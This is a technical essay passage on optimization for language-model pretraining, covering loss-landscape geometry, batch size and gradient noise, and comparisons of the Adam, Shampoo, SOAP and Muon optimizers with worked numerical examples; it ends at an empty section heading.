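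The practical saving so far is modest and depends on which checkpoints the developer needs. Wen and colleagues trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters to get good checkpoints after 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. Their method cuts the learning rate before each checkpoint, then raises it again and continues from the same weights. One such run used 200 billion tokens and gave results comparable to three separate runs that used 350 billion in total, each with a gradual schedule tuned for its own length. A developer who needs only the final model saves nothing. Cutting the learning rate may not be the only way to remove the bouncing. *Through the River* (2025) finds that a "schedule-free" version of AdamW follows the river without a decay phase.

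The river also offers another way to understand momentum. Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, study a form in which the optimizer takes a weighted average of past gradients instead of a running total. When the river is very flat and bends slowly, this averaging hardly changes the speed downstream at a given learning rate. It damps the jumps across the valley, so that the optimizer can tolerate a learning rate larger by a factor of about

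(1 + β) / (1 − β)

where β is the weight on the past average. At β = 0.9, the factor is 19. When Lu and colleagues trained a small language model on simple stories, the largest usable learning rate followed this formula for SGD with momentum and showed a similar trend for Adam. On this account, momentum saves steps mainly by making larger ones safe.

The proofs about the river valley need stronger assumptions than the general picture does. Wen and colleagues assume a single flattest direction, separated by a gap in curvature from all the others, but the measured spectrum of a 150-million-parameter language model declined gradually. The conditions in Lu and colleagues' proof together require the river's curvature to be less than about 10⁻³⁶ of the largest curvature in the valley. They say that they chose the constants for convenience and did not try to optimize them, so the result may hold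 much more widely. As it stands, the proof covers only an idealized valley, so the evidence for real models comes from experiments.

Gong, Liu and Teng (2025), in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, loosen the definition of the river to include every direction whose curvature is below a chosen threshold. They then distinguish U-shaped valleys, whose walls have similar curvatures and surround a broad, flat floor, from V-shaped valleys, whose curvatures vary widely and whose channel is narrow. They conjecture that standard transformers have U-shaped valleys, where training gets stuck on the floor, and that looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times, have V-shaped ones.

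One argument reverses the usual view of uneven curvature. If movement across the valley also changes the slope along the river, descending the walls can push the parameters downstream. The push lasts longer where a wall is gentle, and its maximum total grows with the sum of 1/curvature over the walls. That sum is 2 for two walls with curvature 1, but 101 if one of them has curvature 0.01 instead. The maximum also depends on how strongly the walls and the river interact, and the actual push may be smaller.

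Gong and colleagues drew the conjecture from models with a single attention layer, trained on short artificial sequences. After 150 passes through the data, the looped model's accuracy on hard sequences rose from about 45% to 55%, while the standard model had stopped improving. But the looped model also applied its layer three times per prediction, so its advantage may have come from being able to represent more complex patterns. In the same toy setting, starting with the standard model and switching to the looped one made training about 1.26 times as fast as using the looped model throughout.

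### Batch size and the shape of the basin

The 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues followed the loss landscape through longer runs. They trained their main models on educational web pages for between 50 and 1,000 tokens per parameter, far more than the roughly 20 that give the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. They tracked the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian early in training. They also plotted the loss along one random direction, which they kept fixed throughout a run so that they could compare the curve's shape at different steps.

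The quick early fall in sharpness is the opposite of the steady rise that Cohen and colleagues saw in 2021. The two studies used different models and training methods, and Zhou and colleagues note that most earlier evidence for rising sharpness came from small networks. They saw the same fall in models with up to 530 million parameters and with other optimizers. The fall explains why a larger peak learning rate usually needs a longer warmup, although that relationship did not hold at the highest rate they tried.

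An experiment on the later part of training used a 170-million-parameter model, trained for 20,480 steps at each of five batch sizes between 0.49 million and 7.8 million tokens. The largest batches gave the lowest loss after the same number of steps, but they used about 160 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for the smallest. Loss fell faster per token with small batches. Plots of the loss landscape showed wider basins for small batches and deeper ones for large batches.

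Zhou and colleagues explain this with a formula from statistical physics. If noisy training could run long enough to settle into a stable pattern, it would favor the basin with the lowest value of

loss at the bottom + (τ/2) × sum of the logarithms of the curvatures

The noise scale τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose two basins have losses of 2.00 and 2.05, and their curvature differs in only one direction, where it is 100 in the first and 1 in the second. Training favors the first basin, which has the lower loss, until τ exceeds about 0.022. Above that, it favors the second, because noise makes the narrower first basin harder to stay in.

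The formula predicts that lowering the learning rate and enlarging the batch have similar effects, and they did in the experiments. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or doing both by a factor of 4 gave nearly identical loss curves. Dividing the learning rate by 4 without changing the batch size gave a different curve.

This suggests keeping batches small until progress slows. Zhou and colleagues started at 0.49 million tokens and multiplied the batch by four whenever the loss leveled off, up to 7.8 million. They reached nearly the same final loss as a run that used the largest batch throughout, with about a quarter of the tokens and therefore about a quarter of the arithmetic. But that baseline was inefficient, because early in training a 7.8-million-token batch makes less progress per token than a smaller one. Both runs also held the learning rate constant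 after warmup. Lowering it at the end, as some developers already do, provides much of the same noise reduction, so changing the batch size as well is unlikely to reduce the tokens they need fourfold.

The claim about wide and deep basins is less certain than the loss curves. The late-training plots use random directions, and Li and colleagues showed for image classifiers that the scale of the weights can distort how wide a basin looks in such plots. The formula also assumes extremely small steps and enough time to move between basins. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain why runs that enlarged the batch at different times ended up on the same loss curve.

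### Why removing the oscillation may not be a free gain

In the three-parameter valley, oscillation keeps the walls from getting steeper. If an optimizer held x at zero, the loss would immediately fall by about 1 on average and z would move as before, but the steepness s would keep rising. By the time s reached 150, any small disturbance in x would double at every step, and the developer would have to lower the learning rate, which would slow the motion along the floor. Song's networks trained well without the steep part of their updates, so this problem is not always serious.

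Cohen and colleagues make a stronger version of this argument for adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each slope. According to their 2025 analysis, the oscillation steers these optimizers toward regions of low curvature, where they can take larger steps. The researchers consider this a key reason that adaptive optimizers work well. If they are right, some of the motion that looks wasted at one step makes later progress faster.

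Oscillation and noise may also lead to a better model at the same loss. Many studies have found that networks in flatter regions do better on new data. Hong Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that among language models with the same pre-training loss, those in flatter regions tended to do better on later tasks. These findings are correlations, and flatness is hard to compare fairly between networks.

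Noise probably helps generalization less when a language model sees each passage about once, because its training loss is close to its loss on new text. In the runs by Zhou and colleagues, less noise late in training also meant a lower loss on held-out text. An optimizer that removed the noise from the start could still make the model worse in ways this loss does not measure, so a fair test would also compare the finished models on later tasks.

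## Optimizers that correct for curvature, and the gains measured

Newton's method would let an optimizer move quickly along flat directions without overshooting in steep ones, but the matrix it needs is far too big for a large network. Practical optimizers use a substitute that takes less computation. Adam has been the usual choice for language models for years, and Shampoo, SOAP and Muon are among the best-tested alternatives. Published estimates of how much training compute these alternatives save range from almost none to half.

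All four use the gradients that training already computes. If we multiply the slopes of every pair of parameters at each step and average the products over many steps, we get a table as big as the Hessian. This table, the empirical Fisher matrix, is a rough stand-in for the Gauss-Newton matrix when the loss measures surprise. For one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the table would have about 280 trillion entries, so an optimizer can keep only a small part of it or a compressed version.

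A small example shows how the four rules differ. In a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the weights and their gradient, G, are both 2 × 2 matrices. Suppose the rows of G are (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). G then scales the input (1, 1) by 10, giving (10, 10), and the input (1, −1) by 0.1, giving (0.1, −0.1). These two factors are the singular values of G. A plain gradient step would therefore change the layer's response to (1, 1) 100 times as much as its response to (1, −1).

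### Adam: one scale per parameter

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its slope and one of its squared slope:

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × slope

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × slope²

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages early in the run because they start at zero. AdamW, the version most developers use, adds weight decay.

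The values of v are the diagonal of the big table, the entries that pair each parameter with itself. Adam doesn't use the other entries. It also divides by the square root of v, whereas Newton's method would divide by the curvature itself, so Adam only partially corrects for curvature.

On the first step, m/√v is 1 for every positive slope, so Adam turns G into a matrix of ones. That matrix sends (1, 1) to (2, 2) and (1, −1) to (0, 0), so the weak direction disappears from the update. This happens because the direction combines all four parameters, and Adam rescales each one separately.

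### Shampoo and SOAP: scales for combinations of parameters

Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer introduced in 2018, keeps two smaller tables for each layer. L is a running average of G × Gᵀ, where Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns swapped, and it records how the slopes for different outputs vary together. R is the same average of Gᵀ × G and does this for the inputs. The original update is

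L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4)

This effectively approximates the big table by a product of two small ones, one for outputs and one for inputs. In the example, before any averaging, L and R both have eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01. Raised to the power −1/4, these become 0.316 and 3.16. The gradient in the strong direction becomes 10 × 0.316 × 0.316 = 1, and the gradient in the weak direction becomes 0.1 × 3.16 × 3.16 = 1. The update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and changes the response to both kinds of input equally.

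The compute needed to calculate the inverse powers grows with the cube of the layer's width, and the calculation can be unstable (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*). Developers therefore often split each matrix into blocks and treat the blocks separately. They may also use grafting, which takes the step's direction from Shampoo and its size from Adam.

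SOAP, from 2024, uses the eigenvectors of L and R as coordinate axes. It rotates the gradient onto those axes, runs Adam there and rotates the result back. In the example, one axis is "entries agree" and the other is "entries are opposite". The rotated gradient has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal, and Adam turns both into 1. SOAP measures the scale of each direction with a separate running average for every rotated coordinate, whereas Shampoo infers it from two factors. If the axes are the original ones, SOAP is exactly AdamW.

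### Muon: equal singular values

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, stores only a running average of the gradient, M, and no record of past curvature. To compute an update, it orthogonalizes M, setting all the singular values to about 1 without changing the singular vectors. If M = U × Σ × Vᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, the update is approximately U × Vᵀ.

Applying this to G gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same as Shampoo. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) shows that Shampoo without its running averages reduces to Muon's update, so the two match exactly for any single gradient.

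Finding U and V exactly is slow, so Muon approximates their product with matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very fast. It first divides the matrix by its overall size, so that the singular values 10 and 0.1 become 1.00 and 0.01. Then it repeats a step called a Newton–Schulz iteration. In Jordan's version, each round changes every singular value s to

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

| Round | Strong direction | Weak direction |
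|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both values end near 0.7 instead of 1, which does little harm because the learning rate sets the step size. Precision may still matter a little, since a model with 30 billion parameters reached a slightly lower loss when Khona and colleagues computed the orthogonalization exactly than it did with ordinary Muon.

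The weak direction now counts 100 times as much, relative to the strong one, as it did in the gradient. This helps if its slope is a real signal, since lasting progress in a valley comes from directions with small slopes. But if the slope is mostly noise, Muon amplifies the noise by the same factor. Averaging gradients first and using large batches both reduce this risk.

Muon updates only the weight matrices inside the network. Developers usually use Adam for the embedding layer at the start and the unembedding layer at the end. Meterez and colleagues found most of the largest eigenvalues in the unembedding layer, so Muon doesn't act on some of the steepest directions. None of the four optimizers corrects for how changing one layer's weights affects the slopes in another.

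### What they cost in memory and time

Each stored number usually takes 4 bytes, so AdamW's two averages need about 8 gigabytes per billion parameters (Ranganath, 2026, *Navigating LLM Valley*). The table shows how much memory each optimizer needs for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

| Optimizer | What it stores | Memory | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Averages of the slopes and squared slopes | 134 MB | A few operations per parameter |
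| Shampoo | Average gradient, L and R | 201 MB | Inverse powers of L and R |
| SOAP | Both of AdamW's averages, L, R and their eigenvectors | 403 MB | Rotations, and updating the eigenvectors |
| Muon | Average gradient | 67 MB | About 15 matrix multiplications |

SOAP needs more memory when layers are long and narrow. Khona and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that has layers with 4,096 inputs and 21,504 outputs. A full L for such a layer has 462 million entries, and SOAP would store over six times as much as AdamW. Dividing the layer's weight matrix into square blocks reduces this to three times as much.

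A short calculation gives Muon's extra arithmetic. For a layer with n inputs and n outputs, one matrix multiplication takes about 2n³ operations. Five rounds of three multiplications take 30n³. Training the same layer on a batch of B tokens takes 6n²B, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter and token. Muon therefore adds a fraction

30n³ / 6n²B = 5n / B

With n = 4,096, this is 2% for a batch of 1 million tokens but 20% for a batch of 100,000. In *AdamW or Muon?*, the blogger lucaslingle reports from experience that part of Muon's running time doesn't depend on the batch size and can still be significant at realistic batch sizes.

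The fraction is higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many "expert" blocks. Muon has to process the matrices of all the experts, even though each expert trains on only a small share of the batch. NVIDIA measured the slowdown on its GB300 chips with two such models. With Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each chip did 1,051 trillion useful operations per second using AdamW and 1,029 trillion using Muon, a loss of 2.1%. The loss was 3.8% for the much smaller Qwen3 30B. These are NVIDIA's own figures for software it had carefully optimized, so a developer with ordinary code may lose more.

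### From twofold savings to 1.1-fold

Shampoo's best-known result comes from AlgoPerf, a public contest that measures how long training algorithms take to reach a set result on several tasks. The hardware is fixed, and entrants may change only the algorithm. Shampoo beat Adam by 28%, which is a 1.28x speedup if the figure means extra speed and 1.39x if it means time saved. Because the contest measures elapsed time, the result already accounts for Shampoo's longer steps.

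The largest well-known claim is for Muon. In 2025, Jingyuan Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. Qiu and colleagues describe the result as a consistent twofold speedup for models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Liu's team fitted each optimizer's loss as a power of total compute, using runs of roughly the compute-optimal length. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) objects that such a fit merges model size and the amount of data into one number. The fit therefore can't show how the advantage changes when a developer trains a small model for much longer.

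Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The team, which overlaps with the one behind the river-valley picture, suspected that many claimed gains came from badly tuned baselines. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Runs were one to eight times the compute-optimal length, which they took to be 20 tokens per parameter.

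For models up to 520 million parameters, the researchers tuned the optimizers one setting at a time. They tried a range of values for one setting, such as the learning rate, while holding everything else fixed, and kept the best. They repeated this for weight decay, warmup, batch size and the other settings until no change helped. This would have taken too much compute for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, so they extrapolated its best settings from the smaller models.

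To measure speedup, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against training tokens for each model size. If an optimizer reached a loss in 10 billion tokens that AdamW would need 14 billion to reach, its speedup was 1.4. The saving in computation is nearly as large as the saving in tokens, because they estimate that a well-implemented matrix optimizer adds less than 10% to the computation per step.

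The largest speedup was about 1.4x, for the 130-million-parameter model, and the best speedups fell to roughly 1.3x for the next two sizes. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, Muon and SOAP reached only about 1.1x, as did NAdamW, a version of AdamW that uses a slightly different form of momentum and no matrices. The small gain in loss didn't carry over to ordinary language tests, where the AdamW model averaged 67.15% and the Muon model 66.98%.

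When Muon saves only 1.1-fold in tokens, its overhead matters. If it slows training by 2% to 4%, as it does on NVIDIA's chips, the saving in time is 1.06- to 1.08-fold. A 10% overhead would cancel the saving.

### Tuning

Wen and colleagues found that changing only the peak learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model of about 100 million parameters. They started from the training recipe published for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which many papers that claimed large gains had used as their baseline. The recipe set the peak learning rate at 0.0006, and the best value Wen and colleagues found in tests of a model this size was 0.008.

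Such problems can be hard to spot. The developers of Sophia, an optimizer that estimates the diagonal of the Hessian directly, tuned AdamW's learning rate properly and claimed a twofold speedup. But their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Sophia gave no significant speedup for models below 500 million parameters. Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, reached a similar conclusion with models of 2.7 billion parameters. They tried 365 combinations of settings for each optimizer on a small model and transferred the best to the large one. Sophia, AdamW and a simpler optimizer called Lion finished training with similar results, and the AdamW models did best on later tests.

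Giving every optimizer the same settings is also unfair. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that AdamW's learning rate is far too high for Muon when developers adapt a finished model to new tasks. Comparing runs before they end can also make the worse optimizer look better, because the loss curves of different optimizers may cross several times while the learning rate falls.

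Small tuning errors have large effects because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

### Model size

The fall from 1.4x to 1.1x is the most worrying part of the result, because the models that cost the most to train are hundreds of times larger. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from a fit to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

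Qiu and colleagues dispute the trend. They think the gains seem to shrink because researchers don't know how to set a new optimizer's learning rate and weight decay on models too large to tune. They worked out how each optimizer's learning rate should change with the network's width and depth, and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a speedup of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters under these rules, but the speedup quickly vanished under the wrong ones. They also found that these optimizers do best with a somewhat larger model than AdamW does for the same compute budget, so a comparison at AdamW's ideal size slightly understates their advantage.

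The corrected Chinchilla formula can be used to estimate the tuning error that would reconcile the two studies. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model at its longest run, 193 billion tokens, a 1.1-fold saving in tokens is equivalent to lowering the loss by about 0.005 nats, and a 1.4-fold saving by about 0.018. If Muon's extrapolated settings raised its loss by 0.013 nats, that would explain the whole disagreement. Wen and colleagues tested their extrapolation at this model size and found that it gave a loss within 0.003 nats of the best settings, but they tested only AdamW at the shortest run length. Poor settings for Muon are therefore a plausible explanation, though the calculation is rough because the formula comes from different models and text.

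### Batch size and length of run

A third benchmark, by Andrei Semenov and colleagues in 2025, covered models with up to 720 million parameters and ranked the optimizers differently. According to *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), AdEMAMix and MARS, two relatives of Adam, were particularly strong with the larger models and batches, while Muon and SOAP could lead in shorter runs.

Wen and colleagues trace much of the difference to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and AdEMAMix and MARS are good at averaging out noise. Larger batches have less noise to remove, so correcting for curvature helps more. Hardware partly determined the batch sizes. Semenov's team seems to have used one to eight chips, while Wen's team used a larger cluster that small batches would have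 left partly idle.

Longer runs appear to increase the gain, whereas larger models reduce it. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the speedup of matrix-based optimizers over AdamW grew with the amount of training text. Muon was the best of these optimizers up to four times the compute-optimal length, and SOAP overtook it in longer runs. Wen and colleagues suspect that SOAP's running averages of squared slopes, which Muon lacks, become more useful as training goes on.

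*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) extends the comparison to much longer runs. Across most run lengths, AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon and 1.3 to 1.7 times as many as SOAP. SOAP's advantage reached about 1.9x for a 51-million-parameter model trained for 128 times the standard length. These gains exceed any that Wen and colleagues measured, but some of SOAP's may come from its weight decay, which changed over the run while AdamW's stayed fixed. ADANA, an optimizer without a matrix preconditioner, trailed both in shorter runs but caught up with Muon as the runs grew longer. Better schedules may therefore achieve some of the same gains as matrix methods.

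The long runs better reflect how developers train small models in practice than the short runs do, but no one has yet shown that a gain of 1.7x or 1.9x holds for a large model trained for equally long.

### Tests and use in large models

In the largest recent comparison, Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a mixture-of-experts model on 3 trillion tokens, using roughly 5 × 10²² operations. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. With the same batch size of 25 million tokens, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW and had fewer sudden spikes. Muon also worked with batches two and three times as large, whereas AdamW became unstable or gained little as batches grew. Larger batches mainly shorten the elapsed time of training.

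These results count against the prediction that Muon falls behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, although they come from a mixture-of-experts model trained with very large batches, a different setting from the one Wen and colleagues extrapolated to. In later tests, at equal batch size, the Muon model scored 2.9 points higher than the AdamW model in math, 0.3 points higher on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), and the same in coding.

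A second model, with 72 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, scored 4.5 points higher in coding and 3.3 lower in math with Muon than with AdamW. The Muon run also used twice the batch size and, unlike the AdamW run, increased it gradually, so the differences may not be due entirely to the optimizer.

At these sizes, Khona and colleagues used a method from Liu's team instead of tuning each optimizer from scratch. They chose Muon's learning rate so that its updates would have the same typical size as AdamW's. Qiu and colleagues argue that this rule is wrong for networks of increasing width. If they are right, Muon's advantage could be larger than NVIDIA measured.

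SOAP needed changes before it could train large models. To save time, its standard software updates the eigenvectors only every ten steps or so and leaves the newest gradient out of the calculation. With large batches, the loss surface changes so quickly early in training that these eigenvectors are out of date. A model with 621 million parameters oscillated violently but recovered, while one with 8 billion diverged. Updating the eigenvectors at every step, with the current gradient included, removed the oscillations. With a further change to how it estimates L and R, SOAP did slightly better than Muon on a 30-billion-parameter model. Before these changes, SOAP would have done much worse than AdamW in a test at this scale because of a shortcut in the code.

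Some developers have already switched to Muon. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a variant called MuonClip, and NVIDIA lists GLM-5, another large open-weight model, among those trained with Muon. Companies risk a great deal of money on this choice, so it is good evidence that Muon works at this scale. It is weaker evidence of how much Muon helps, because measuring that would require a second full-size run with a well-tuned AdamW.

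### The modded-nanogpt benchmark and an unpublished optimizer

Modded-nanogpt is a public competition, started by Keller Jordan, to train a small GPT with 124 million parameters as efficiently as possible. In one track, entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate, while the model, data and architecture stay fixed, according to Prime Intellect, a company that has set AI agents to work on it. The winner reaches a target loss in the fewest steps, and results must be clear enough to rule out a lucky random start. Running time doesn't count, so an optimizer can do any amount of arithmetic per step.

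Muon is the reference optimizer on this track and the starting point for most entries, yet in June 2026 retuning alone cut the number of steps it needed from 3,325 to 3,250, or by 2.3%. In the same episode, a numerical fix improved Shampoo's result. A rival that had beaten the old Muon setting by 50 steps would have looked like an advance, but it would have lost to the retuned Muon. At this scale, a lead of 1% or 2% is weak evidence that one update rule is better than another.

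Rohan Anil, who helped adapt Shampoo to large networks, claims that an unpublished optimizer beats the Shampoo family by as much as Shampoo beats AdamW. If Shampoo's advantage is 1.4x, the new optimizer would need about half as much training as AdamW. If it is 1.1x, the new optimizer's gain over AdamW would be only 1.2x. Without a paper, other researchers can't yet repeat the comparison with a well-tuned baseline. Many earlier claims of twofold gains fell to 1.4x or less when tested that way.

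## A near-exact curvature step, and the limit set by gradient noise

Muon, SOAP and Shampoo correct for curvature only roughly, and in careful tests they mostly improve training efficiency by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. A more exact correction might help much more, but how much depends on the batch size, because correcting for curvature does not remove the noise that comes from estimating each gradient on a batch of data.

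### How noisy a gradient is

Suppose the true slope of the loss along one parameter, averaged over all the training text, is 1. Slopes measured on single passages vary with a standard deviation of, say, 30, so a step based on one passage would be almost pure noise. Averaging over B passages divides that standard deviation by √B, so the noise is as large as the true slope with 900 passages and a tenth as large with 90,000.

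McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, extend this comparison to all parameters at once:

noise scale = tr(S) / |G|²

G is the true gradient, and |G|² is the sum of its squared slopes. S is the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples, and tr(S) is the sum of the variances of all the slopes. In the one-parameter case, the noise scale is 900/1, or 900 passages.

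For a loss that is locally a bowl with equal curvature in every direction, the best possible learning rate gives an expected reduction in loss per step of

largest possible reduction / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

A batch as large as the noise scale therefore achieves half of what a noise-free gradient would. A batch ten times the noise scale achieves 91%, and one a tenth of the noise scale achieves 9%.

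Averaged over a whole run, this leads to a trade-off between steps and data:

(steps / fewest steps − 1) × (examples / fewest examples − 1) = 1

Training takes the fewest steps with very large batches and the fewest examples with very small ones. The critical batch size is the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps. For example, a hypothetical run that needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens has a critical batch size of 1 million tokens.

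| Tokens per step | Steps | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |

At the critical batch size, both costs are exactly twice their minimum.

McCandlish and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, a language model and game-playing agents, tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size. Most runs fitted the trade-off curve well. The noise scale, which they could measure in a single run, predicted the critical batch size to within about an order of magnitude. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a small image model to at least 10 million observations for an agent playing the video game Dota 2.

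The noise scale also typically grew tenfold or more during a run, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls while the noise stays about the same. That helps explain why Zhou and colleagues needed less training text when they started with small batches and enlarged them later. At a given loss, the noise scale of the language models hardly depended on their size. But larger models reach lower losses, so they end up with higher noise scales.

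The formula assumes a single noise level for the whole gradient. McCandlish and colleagues warn that the gradient's components can have very different noise scales, which matters for any optimizer that treats steep and flat directions differently.

### Why exact curvature helps most at large batches

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, study this with a noisy quadratic model, a bowl-shaped loss whose slopes carry random noise. They assume that the noise in each eigenvector's direction is independent of the rest, so each direction can be analyzed separately. With learning rate η, curvature h, single-example noise variance c and batch size B, the expected excess loss in one direction after t steps is

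(1 − ηh)^(2t) × starting loss + [1 − (1 − ηh)^(2t)] × ηc / (2B(2 − ηh))

The first term is the initial error, which decays during training. The second is the loss that gradient noise sustains, which rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. Newton's method divides the learning rate η by the curvature h in each direction. The initial error then shrinks at the same rate in every direction, but in flat directions the method amplifies the noise along with the signal.

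The earlier two-parameter bowl, with curvatures of 100 and 1, shows the effect. As before, both parameters start at 1, a single example adds noise with variance 1 to each slope, and the goal is an expected excess loss of 0.01. The table gives the fewest steps each method needs with its best constant learning rate.

| Examples per step | Gradient descent: steps | Gradient descent: examples | Newton: steps | Newton: examples |
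|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 264 | 264 | 152 | 152 |
| 10 | 125 | 1,250 | 15 | 150 |
| 100 | 105 | 10,500 | 1 | 100 |

Correcting exactly for curvature, as Newton's method does, cuts the number of steps by a factor of 1.7 when the batch is a single example and by a factor of 105 when it is 100. With one example, gradient noise forces both methods to take small steps, so Newton's method gains little from being able to take large ones. With 100, only the need to stay stable along the steep direction limits gradient descent's step size, and Newton's method doesn't have that limit.

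The number of examples has a floor that no optimizer can get under. For the case in which each direction's noise variance equals its curvature, Zhang and colleagues put the lowest achievable expected loss at

d / 2N

where d is the number of parameters and N the number of examples seen. With 10,000 parameters, a loss of 0.01 requires at least 500,000 examples. In their simulations, plain gradient descent with small batches came close to this floor once they optimized how its learning rate fell over the run. A perfect preconditioner could have saved very little data there. Its advantage in this model is that it can use large batches, and so take few steps, without needing much more data.

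Real networks behaved similarly. Zhang and colleagues trained four image models and a small transformer with SGD, Adam and K-FAC, an older method that approximates each layer's curvature with two small matrices. K-FAC had the largest critical batch size in every case. At small batch sizes, momentum made no difference, but Adam and K-FAC sometimes reduced the number of steps needed.

Correcting for curvature can also do harm. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) construct a bowl-shaped loss with one flat, noisy direction and one steep, noise-free direction. They prove that gradient descent beats Newton's method on this loss when each batch is a single example, but does worse when each batch contains all the data. This holds even when each method uses its best learning rate and momentum.

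They then trained a small language model on about 1.7 billion tokens with five optimizers, retuning each one at every batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million it came third, 0.021 nats behind Shampoo. The proof doesn't explain why Shampoo would do better than SOAP, since both correct for curvature.

Dang and colleagues also took checkpoints from a Muon run with 128,000-token batches and continued training with batches 16 times larger, raising the learning rate fourfold, following a common rule. The loss was soon higher than in the original run. They then repeated the experiment but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions. This removed 35% to 59.5% of the difference in loss for most of the run, while keeping the small-batch updates in 768 random directions changed the difference by at most 3%. The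 effect vanished near the end, after the learning rate had fallen. Much of the short-term penalty for large batches therefore comes from a small number of directions that remain steep even after Muon's rescaling, which suggests that a better curvature correction could reduce it.

Meterez and colleagues looked for the batch size at which noise stops being the main limit on the learning rate. Using the bowls fitted to their 150-million-parameter model, they varied the learning rate and batch size to see when training diverged. With batches of up to 64 passages, or about 65,000 tokens, noise set the limit, and shrinking the batch could cause divergence. With 1,024 passages, or about a million tokens, sharpness set the limit. For a model of this size, the change seems to happen somewhere between those two batch sizes.

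### The Gauss-Newton matrix

A direct test of what practical optimizers forgo needs a far more exact curvature correction than they use. Newton's method is a poor choice even for an expensive experiment, because negative curvature reverses its steps. Abreu and colleagues used the Gauss-Newton matrix instead. A language model turns its parameters into scores for the possible next tokens, and the loss depends on those scores. The Hessian therefore has two parts:

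Hessian = Jᵀ × C × J + (slope of the loss in each score × curvature of that score, added over all scores)

J is the table of how much each score changes with each parameter, and C is the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores. The first part, averaged over the data, is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It leaves out the curvature of the scores with respect to the parameters. For the usual language-model loss, C has no negative eigenvalues, so the Gauss-Newton matrix has none either.

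An invented network with one parameter, θ, outputs θ² when the right answer is 9. Its loss is ½(θ² − 9)², and training starts at θ = 1, where the loss is 32 and its slope is −16. The output changes there by 2 per unit of θ, and C is 1, so the Gauss-Newton curvature is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The second part is −8 × 2 = −16, which makes the full curvature −12.

- Newton's method moves θ to 1 − (−16)/(−12), or about −0.33, and the loss rises to 39.5.
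- The Gauss-Newton step moves θ to 1 − (−16)/4, or 5. The direction is right but the step is too long, and the loss rises to 128.
- Half of the Gauss-Newton step moves θ to 3, where the loss is zero.

The Gauss-Newton step overshoots because it treats the output as a straight line. That line starts from 1 and rises by 2 per unit, so it reaches 9 at θ = 5, while the true output curves upward and reaches 9 at a smaller θ. A line search, which tries several fractions of the step and keeps the best one, corrects the error.

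The Gauss-Newton matrix often works better than the Hessian, even though researchers usually describe it as an approximation to the Hessian. *Error whitening* (2026) explains this by treating Gauss-Newton as a different method, one that applies Newton's method to the network's outputs and then finds the parameter change that comes closest to producing the desired outputs. In the example, the Gauss-Newton step aims for an output of 9, whereas ordinary Newton looks for a point where the slope in θ is zero and moves toward the local maximum of the loss at θ = 0.

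### How the experiment took each step

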